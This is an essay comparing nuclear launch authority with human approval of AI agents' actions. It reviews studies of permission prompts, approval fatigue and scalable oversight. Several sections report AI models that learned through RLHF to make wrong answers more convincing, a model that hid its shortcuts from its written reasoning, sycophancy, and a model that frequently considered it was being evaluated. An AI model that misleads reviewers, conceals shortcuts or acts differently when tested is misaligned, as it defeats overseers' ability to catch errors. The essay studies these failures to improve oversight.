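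An organisation can also create time pressure when the situation does not. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports from 2023 and 2024 that the output of AI-generated targets in Gaza rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that the Israeli officers reviewing them felt judged by how many they approved. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, retraining the reviewers would not have changed much, because their commanders made that choice.

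Deference is easier to isolate because the Petrov-style experiment compared people with and without AI advice, and the aircraft studies compared machine advice with human advice. The results suggest that trusted advice makes people more willing to act against evidence they can see, and that a human adviser might have much the same effect. But the aircraft advice came from an unnamed analyst in a survey, and the volunteers had no career to protect. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer may fear being blamed personally for overriding a system, while anyone who follows it can blame the machine.

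No experiment randomly assigned people to be experts, so the cadets' results suggest only that some combination of selection, skill and training helps. Showing randomly chosen participants the AI's failure gives clearer evidence about one kind of training, but that evidence comes from only 113 people and a single test crisis.

### Officers are not presidents

The Petrov-style experiment is fairly close to a duty officer's job, since both involve judging whether an alert agrees with some readable data. Real officers have much more training than the volunteers, and since 1980 American officers have had instructions to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers. They should therefore catch more errors than the volunteers did, at least when the feeds are independent. A real crisis would also be more frightening than the experiment and involve much more data. The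 cadets are only partial evidence about duty officers, since they were about 22 years old and were identifying pictures of aircraft.

A president is closer to the participants in the virtual-reality simulation, who heard a conclusion and received a list of options. Students and policy professionals may be reasonable stand-ins in one respect, since presidents also lack practice. Weiner and Kütt's team told Borger that they had found no evidence of any president except Carter taking part in realistic drills. Other presidents occasionally joined tabletop exercises but more often sent someone else. But a president would know that the deaths were real, and might be much more reluctant to cause them than a volunteer wearing a headset. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt doubt that any president would meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making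 during an incoming attack. The simulation gives reason to doubt that a president would calmly weigh the consequences, but it can't show how likely a particular president is to launch.

Long experience could make officers either more or less deferential than volunteers. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. A missile warning system looks consistently accurate most days, because it reports no attack and there is none. But every alarm that has suggested a nuclear attack on the United States or Russia has been false. Officers who know that history resemble the group that saw the AI fail, and they may learn to doubt the system's alarms while trusting it when it reports no attack. Their more likely mistake would then be an error of omission (missing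 an attack that the system fails to report), which neither the Petrov-style experiment nor the aircraft studies tested. A new president who has never taken part in a drill would have little experience with the system's alarms or its normal operation.

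## How well do people check the actions of AI agents?

Nuclear alarms are too rare to show how often people would catch a false one. AI agents ask for approval so often that researchers can directly measure how well people check their requests, by logging users' answers or by planting a request that should be refused.

### The permission prompt

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its manual mode, it stops before most of these actions and shows a permission prompt. An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a question asking whether to proceed. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop being asked about similar commands, hand the checking over to software, or refuse. A refusal usually stops the agent unless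 the user types a reason, in which case the agent reads it and continues working.

Commands that only read information, such as listing the files in a folder, mostly run without an approval prompt. A "don't ask again" answer can also carry over to later sessions on the same project, so the number of prompts people see depends partly on their earlier answers.

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced manual mode with "auto mode" as the default for new sessions on most of its plans. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The company justified the change with a test of how well people had been reviewing such actions.

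### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

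Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests for approval. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been quick to click from the start. Planting several commands in each person's session would help separate the two explanations.

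Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at about that rate, they were only about 11 percentage points more likely to refuse a harmful command than a harmless one overall, and only 2 points more likely after 50 prompts, when their right to refuse would have been close to nominal.

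### What did the testers add to the automated check?

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people refused only 6 that the check allowed. These figures are enough to reconstruct the full results.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

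If a command is stopped whenever the person refuses it or the check blocks it, the two together stop 943 of 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stops 89.0%, so adding a person raises the rate by about half a percentage point. The combined rate is 76 points higher than the rate for a person alone.

Part of the reason is that people and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, not 6. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if every case were independent. The evidence is weaker if the vendor reused a few commands many times, and Anthropic does not say how many different commands there were.

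Shared blind spots explain only a small share of the 110 commands that got past both the testers and the check. If the mistakes of the two had been unrelated, about 100 would still have got through. Most got through because the testers refused so few commands of any kind. More attentive testers with the same blind spots would have stopped more.

The testers also had little evidence independent of the check, because they were judging the same command the check was applied to, in an unfamiliar project. A programmer at work would usually have more information about the project than is available to the check.

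*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a person working with a team of AI agents through three laboratory experiments. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors, which is not obviously better than the testers' 13.6%. But the agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether plots of the results made scientific sense, so the person's catches were more likely to be errors that the agents would have missed. Three experiments with one team cannot establish how common this is, but they show that a person with a low detection rate can still be useful.

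### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to support a change to the product. The company also says users on auto mode produce more work. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which gives some protection against bias. With 1,053 people, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. A larger concern is that the testers may not have behaved as programmers do at work.

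The participants had nothing of their own to lose, and someone who knows that a project exists only for a study might reasonably approve a command that they would refuse on their employer's servers. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which real customers depend on. That advice makes sense only if people pay much more attention when the stakes are obvious, which the study did not test.

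Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if the reviewing helped.

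No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment with programmers. The software developer Simon Willison, who often writes about the security of AI tools, accepted its main point in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's. He agreed that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep a system safe. He asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the automated check, but not of the result about people.

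The closest independent experiment gave a much better result for human review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their detection rate therefore exceeded their false-refusal rate by about 0.54.

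Several features of Yan's experiment made the task easier. More than a third of the proposals were excessive, so participants had no long run of harmless requests to get used to. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. On average, participants answered all 18 prompts in less than two and a half minutes. They had also just said which kinds of action they would want an assistant to take. Even so, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they thought the call was helpful. Some of the "misses" were probably differences of opinion about what the assistant should do.

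Yan's results also suggest that fatigue alone doesn't explain careless approval. Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant could always do them, never do them or had to ask. Most chose "ask". People in this group saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. The comparison is exploratory, because the rules people chose determined which prompts they saw. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

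### Why do people approve commands but reject plans?

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It gave a figure of 93% in an earlier engineering post. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users check carelessly, since most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, thirteen times the rate at which they reject individual commands.

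The 39% figure shows that many users engage with plans, but it does not measure how often they catch mistakes, so it does not show that people are thirteen times better at checking plans. A user may reject a safe plan because they dislike its method. Anthropic's documentation explains that the refusal option for a plan reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change. Anthropic has not published the share of rejected plans that contained a real mistake, or the share of mistaken plans that users approved.

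People may engage more when they approve a plan because it gives them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most commercial permission prompts show only a raw command on a single line, which is less information than a plan or a file change provides. For example, a command to run a setup script does not show what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 user reports about agents and files. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

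A survey of 203 developers suggests that people treat an agent's actions differently from the code it writes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a privileged command or opening a sensitive file, without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully read most or all of the agent's code (61%) and among the rest (67%). Developers who routinely inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. This fits the idea that people review better when they have something concrete to look at, although careful people may simply check both code and actions more closely.

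Developers who knew about the risks did not report reviewing agents' actions more closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more casual approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These are volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of any sign that awareness or high stakes made people more careful.

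### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Many people stop answering approval prompts altogether. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips nearly all of them. This might mean users have given up on oversight, or have found a better way to do it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) supports the second explanation. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work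 and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action.

The change of strategy is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that the new strategy catches errors. Anthropic had its own model classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In about 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Manual approval was then the default, so beginners may have approved each step only because nobody had told them how to change the setting.

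Interruptions also come after the agent has started work. That is often good enough in programming, where people can test and undo most changes. In a broader sample of its models' use, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of agents' actions irreversible. Watching an agent work is a poor substitute for approving such actions in advance, since a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can react.

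Wu and colleagues found some support for Anthropic's interpretation, since 57% of the developers they studied said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. But developers who gave agents more freedom did not report more safeguards, and they tended to review actions less closely when the agent did ask for approval.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Overseers may recover from fatigue overnight, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that they also face a slower and more lasting problem, summarised as "oversight degrades the overseer". To catch an agent's mistakes, people need knowledge of the task, an understanding of what the agent is doing and the habit of looking for contrary evidence. They develop these abilities by doing the work that the agent now does. A more capable agent also needs correcting less often, so its overseer gets less practice and is least prepared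 when a rare, serious error appears. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

Reports from people who use agents fit this account. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who found agents' code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and argued that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Samir Passi is also one of Mitchell's co-authors, so these are not three independent groups. But a user interviewed for a different project made a similar point, saying "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI now generated everything.

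There is less evidence of a lasting decline. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lost skills, weaker critical thinking and, in one early experiment, reduced brain connectivity among people who wrote essays with a language model. Those studies mostly concern people who used AI to do a task, not people who checked an agent's actions. None of the evidence described here comes from following the same overseers for months and measuring whether they catch fewer errors. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment occurred within single sessions and came from comparing different people, so it doesn't measure a lasting loss of skill. The claim's name may also be misleading. If the harm comes from no longer doing the work, delegation is what degrades the overseer, and a programmer who reviewed an agent's code in the morning and wrote their own in the afternoon might lose very little.

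Mitchell and colleagues argue that following a long series of actions as they happen is much harder than judging a page of search results, so people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. People may also not notice that they need to adapt. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily found defects that caused a visible failure, but when the code appeared to work, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, some said they knew they were not checking and did not mind, while others had realised it only after something went wrong.

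Early results are discouraging for the idea that better displays would solve the problem, though Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising an agent that uses a web browser. In one case the agent's log listed three items as added to a food order, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. A redesigned display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped 12 people find errors faster. It did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. A study this small could easily miss a modest improvement in accuracy, but the increase in misplaced confidence is worrying.

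A third objection is that human oversight will matter less as agents improve. This has some force. If an agent makes 20 wrong proposals in every thousand and its overseer catches half, ten get through. If a better agent makes only five and its overseer, now out of practice, catches one in ten, four or five get through, so the results improve even though the overseer has become much worse. But this is not very reassuring if the remaining errors are the most harmful ones, and the person approving the work no longer does much to prevent them.

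Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that agents will keep improving if companies train them on people's approvals. Tired overseers may approve fluent, confident summaries, and training would then produce more of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. Mitchell and colleagues do not claim to have observed this feedback loop. If it does occur, an agent's approval rate would rise as its overseers became less careful, and a company that relied on that rate would mistake the rise for progress.

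## Can people approve work they cannot evaluate?

Most of the testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment could presumably have recognised it if they had stopped to read it. More care could have fixed their inattention. An inability to evaluate the work is harder to fix, because an overseer can read everything carefully and still be unable to tell a wrong proposal from a sound one.

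A simple model separates failing to examine a proposal from failing to recognise what is wrong with it. Let *a* be the chance that an overseer properly examines a wrong proposal, and *c* the chance that they recognise the error once they do. If they approve whatever they have not examined, the detection rate is *ac*. An overseer who examines one proposal in five and recognises 80% of the errors in those has a detection rate of 0.16, which full attention would raise to 0.8. If they examine every proposal but recognise only one error in ten, the rate is 0.1, and more attention won't raise it. The value of *c* also depends on time and tools, so a specialist who could find an error in a week may be no more likely than a layman to find it in ten minutes.

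### Plans that wait for a person

The hope that people could approve a very powerful system's plans is older than today's AI agents. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the institute, which worked on the dangers of future AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Both would first calculate which action maximises some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent would then carry out the action, while a tool would summarise the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and some good alternatives.

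Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, had Google Maps in mind. It scores routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He expected a tool to misinterpret some questions, but saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery, since nothing in the program is designed to get the user to say yes. He also thought people could stop reviewing steps that experience had shown to work. Users of coding agents now do something similar when they choose "don't ask again".

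Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the group, replied the same year that producing the summary is itself a hard problem. A chess program's reason for a move may be a search through billions of positions. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists might have no way to confirm how the protein would fold. Designers could require understandable plans, but they would have to define a good explanation in code, and a program that searched for high-scoring explanations might find ones that produced the desired reaction in people without giving them any real understanding. He also doubted that AI would remain an adviser, because most software acts without asking anyone.

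A laboratory could make and test the protein in Yudkowsky's example without following the AI's reasoning, so the example is less hopeless than it looks. Karnofsky was right that programmers can easily separate planning from execution, as every permission prompt does. But companies now train models partly on how people react to their answers, so his reason for not expecting AI to trick people no longer holds.

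In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed" agent, which would estimate how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then take the action with the highest expected rating. It would not pursue a distant goal that its designers might have specified badly. If the overseer rated actions carelessly, Christiano expected the agent to be lacklustre rather than hostile.

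The overseer's ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In an example of Christiano's, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that its overseer knows whether it will. Suppose the agent can cross the bridge or take a detour. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent accepts a 1% risk of disaster to save a few minutes. If the overseer would rate the detour 0.999 even when the bridge is sound, the detour's expected rating is just over 0.999, so the agent takes it. Many approval prompts collect only a yes or no, which gives no information about severity.

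Approval-direction also limits the agent to actions whose value its overseer can see. Christiano later gave the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve it and see what happens, or refuse and give up whatever such designs might have achieved. He proposed starting with an agent of modest ability and a slightly more capable overseer, then strengthening both together, with AI systems helping the overseer. That may work, but safety would then depend on the overseer staying more capable than the agent.

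### A preview comes from the system it describes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a related design in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "genie" for a system that carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next. A genie with a preview would first predict the important results of a command and ask for confirmation. On balance, he favoured using the preview if one were available, because it might reveal a catastrophic error in time.

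The system also produces the preview that people rely on to judge its plan. Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the book, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), point out that any description of a large and complicated future has to leave almost everything out. If the system has misunderstood what people value, the preview will reveal this only if the system directs their attention to the details that would bother them. It can do that only if it knows that those details might matter but is unsure how people would judge them. A system that is confidently wrong will describe a terrible plan as a good one, even when no deception is involved. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* applies the same condition to systems that can consult their users before and during a task, since the system first has to notice that a case is ambiguous.

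Bostrom also suggested comparing the answers of several systems that cannot communicate. Systems trying to mislead people might each give a different false answer, while the truth would be an obvious point of agreement. This is a good idea if the systems fail independently, but models trained on similar data may agree because they share a mistake, like two missile sensors running the same faulty software.

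A persistent system can also get a wrong plan through a review that works fairly well. Suppose an overseer has a 10% chance of approving any wrong plan, and the system revises and resubmits each refused plan without correcting the flaw. If each review is independent, the chance that the overseer eventually approves is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after *n* attempts, which is 27% after three and 65% after ten. Bostrom proposed a veto that reviewers could use only a few times before abandoning the whole project. He wanted to stop them from adjusting every detail of the future to their taste, but a limit on attempts would help here too. Coding agents have no such limit by default, so when a user rejects a plan, the agent writes another.

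### Training on approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developers then train the first model to score highly with the second. Raters can judge only what they can see, so they rate a convincing mistake as highly as a correct answer.

Let *q* be the share of a model's answers that are correct, *s* the share of correct answers that people approve, and *w* the share of wrong answers that they approve. The approval rate is then

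*qs* + (1 − *q*)*w*.

Suppose a model is right half the time (*q* = 0.5), and people approve 80% of its right answers (*s* = 0.8) and 40% of its wrong ones (*w* = 0.4). They then approve 60% of all its answers. Training could raise that to 75% by making the model right 87.5% of the time. It could also reach 75% by leaving accuracy at 50% and making wrong answers convincing enough that people approve 70% of them. When a task is too hard for the model, training may be able to raise approval only in the second way. The result resembles the reports in the prosecutor example, although nobody intends to persuade anyone.

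Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. In a reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of such work had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

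After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setting. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
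| Reading | Predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming task, the detection rate therefore fell from about 70% to 52%, even though the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Those programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a student wrote but failed the full set. In the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. With the first kind of reward, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

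The experiment has serious flaws, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found that the program had cut the reading passages so short that about 87% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that gave the rewards never saw the passage. The model being trained therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have recognized a correct answer, so training could only make the answers more persuasive.

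Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second row of the table, with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original setup. They did not repeat the part with human judges, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes were also more convincing. They agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the 2024 figures show how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

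That criticism seems right. The 2024 experiment is poor evidence about the average chatbot, but it illustrates what can happen when whoever gives the rewards cannot see what would make an answer correct. Its designers seem to have created that condition partly by accident. The same condition arises when an overseer approves work they cannot understand, and a longer context window won't remove it.

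Later work provides evidence of milder versions of the problem. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating, a 48% increase, while four kinds of misleading language, including paltering (using true statements to give a false impression), became more common in a test called Marketplace. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used GPT-4o model because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. The same paper cites earlier research in which people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs.

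Overseers who doubt a model's answer might question the model. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, even though the question contains no new information. A model that changes its answer may have found a mistake or may only be agreeing with the doubt, so its reply is weak evidence of whether the original answer was right.

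Asking a model to explain its answer can make people's approval less reliable. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. People accepted more answers as correct when they could read the model's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. False trust was very high when the explanation gave only an answer's merits, and lowest when it also gave the faults.

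### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This record can help an overseer, because a model that plans to cheat on a test may write down the plan. The record stops being useful if training rewards the model for leaving such plans out of it, whether or not the model cheats.

Google described a case of this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, so someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. But the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

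Such a change makes a clean record less reassuring to an overseer. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of its tasks and leaves 11.2% of those shortcuts out of its record. A task with a clean record then has about a 1.2% chance of containing a shortcut. If the model leaves out 36.4%, the chance is about 3.9%. That is still lower than the 10% chance for an average task, but it is about three times as high as before, and the overseer cannot tell this from the record. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

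An overseer might instead rely on how a model behaved in safety tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and even a model that suspects a test may behave as it otherwise would. Testers could check this by comparing runs in which the model raised the possibility with runs in which it did not, but a 96% rate leaves few of the second kind. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weaker evidence of what the model would do with a real company's servers.

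### Can a weaker judge reach the truth?

Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either. Researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. If one step in a 100-step argument is false, the opponent can point to it, and the judge has to check only that step. The method fails if the opponent cannot find the false step or the judge cannot tell that it is false.

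Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate using questions about stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. These are large improvements, but the judges lacked information more than ability, and a debater could supply what was missing by quoting a sentence.

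The results are less encouraging when the judge lacks skill. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to mathematics, coding and logic, with AI models as judges. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the judges had all the information from the start, debate was not consistently better than letting them answer alone.

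*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how often oversight would succeed as the gap in ability grows. At a gap of 400 Elo points, a stronger chess player would expect to score about 91%. For a gap of that size, bridged by a chain of overseers who each supervise a somewhat stronger system, the paper puts the success rate at 52% for debate but only 10% for finding a deliberate flaw hidden in code. These estimates come from simplified games, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between the tasks, which suggests that how far a weaker overseer can reach depends on the task. All of these judges also had a definite right answer to find, and there may not be one when an overseer has to decide whether a plan is wise.

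### Proofs that a computer can check

People can sometimes approve results they could not have worked out themselves, and mathematics offers the best example. A proof assistant such as Lean is software that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The part that makes the final check is small and applies the same fixed rules whether the proof came from a student or a machine, so a persuasive style has no effect on it. People can therefore accept a proof even if finding it took abilities that no human has.

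In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Mathematicians can accept those 325 or so papers without following every argument. People have to check the other 400 or so by reading them, and few may be able to do that.

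A person still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. If someone accidentally defined "prime number" to include every odd number, a hard statement about primes would become an easy one about odd numbers, and Lean would accept the proof. Reading the definitions and the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. This division of labour suits human oversight well, since people decide what should be proved and software checks the proof.

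### Which decisions have a checker?

Some of an agent's work comes close to this standard. Engineers can write a mathematical specification for a small program and have a computer verify that the code meets it. Most software has only tests, which cover the inputs somebody thought to try, and the students in the 2024 experiment found that three to five tests can prove little. For other actions, ordinary software can check one particular fact, such as whether a backup restores on a spare machine before an agent deletes the original, or whether a payment matches the invoice. These checks are useful because they don't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

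These checks do not establish that the action is a good idea. A perfect backup does not show that the company wants to delete the database, and a correct account number does not show that the supplier delivered anything. Much of the work people might hand to capable agents, such as choosing a business strategy, negotiating a contract or deciding which research to fund, has no such check for the part that matters most. Sometimes the outcome shows whether the decision was good, but only after months or years.

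When answers can be checked but checking takes a lot of work, people can check a random sample. If 5% of a system's answers are wrong, the chance that 60 randomly chosen answers are all correct is about 4.6%, so finding no errors in a sample of that size is good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. Bostrom noted that this method gives no assurance about answers that nobody can check. A deceptive system that could recognise those answers might mislead people only on those. An honest system may also be less reliable on them, because they are probably harder to get right.

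The closest thing to a proof checker in the nuclear procedure is the code that authenticates a launch order. It can make a crew nearly certain that the order is genuine, but an order the president gave because of a false alarm would pass the same check.

Parts of the warning have weaker checks. Software can reject a track that no ballistic missile could physically follow, but the 1979 drill data showed an attack that looked real. A second kind of sensor can confirm that an object exists, but not that somebody launched it on purpose or that it carries a nuclear warhead. There is no check for the decision whether to retaliate, even when every fact about the attack is certain.

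## How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

The nuclear procedure suggests an argument about AI agents in four steps:

1. Launch authority leaves much of the decision's content to upstream processes. Engineers, software and officers settle what the president sees and which responses are on the list.
2. An overseer who has little time, tends to defer and lacks independent evidence discriminates poorly between right and wrong proposals.
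3. People who sign off on the work of capable AI agents are in the same position.
4. So their sign-off will tend to be nominal.

Most writers on AI and nuclear weapons focus on the weapons and do not make this argument about AI agents in general. Two works come closer. *Signals in the Noise* treats the rubber-stamping of AI-selected targets as a warning for human oversight of AI generally. An anonymous online essay, Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Launch Authority*, draws lessons for AI from how states control nuclear launches, but its main lesson is almost the opposite of (4).

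Logically, (4) follows from (2) and (3) alone. The nuclear case is useful because it rules out low stakes as an explanation for careless approval. A programmer may approve a command without much thought because little seems to be at stake, but nobody could think that about a nuclear launch. If oversight can be weak even there, rank and seriousness don't make up for a lack of time and evidence.

The three weaknesses in (2) also multiply. Suppose an overseer approves anything they have not examined, and also approves whenever they defer to the machine. Let *t* be the chance that they have time to examine a proposal, and *r* the chance that they then act on their own judgement. Let *k* be the value of *d* − *f* that they would reach if they always did both. Then

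*d* − *f* = *trk*.

If all three are 0.5, *d* − *f* is about 0.13, so an overseer who is mediocre in each respect is close to nominal overall. Raising one of them to 1 increases *d* − *f* to only 0.25. The model is crude, since people with less time probably also defer more, but it shows why fixing one weakness may achieve little.

### Does the nuclear record support the premises?

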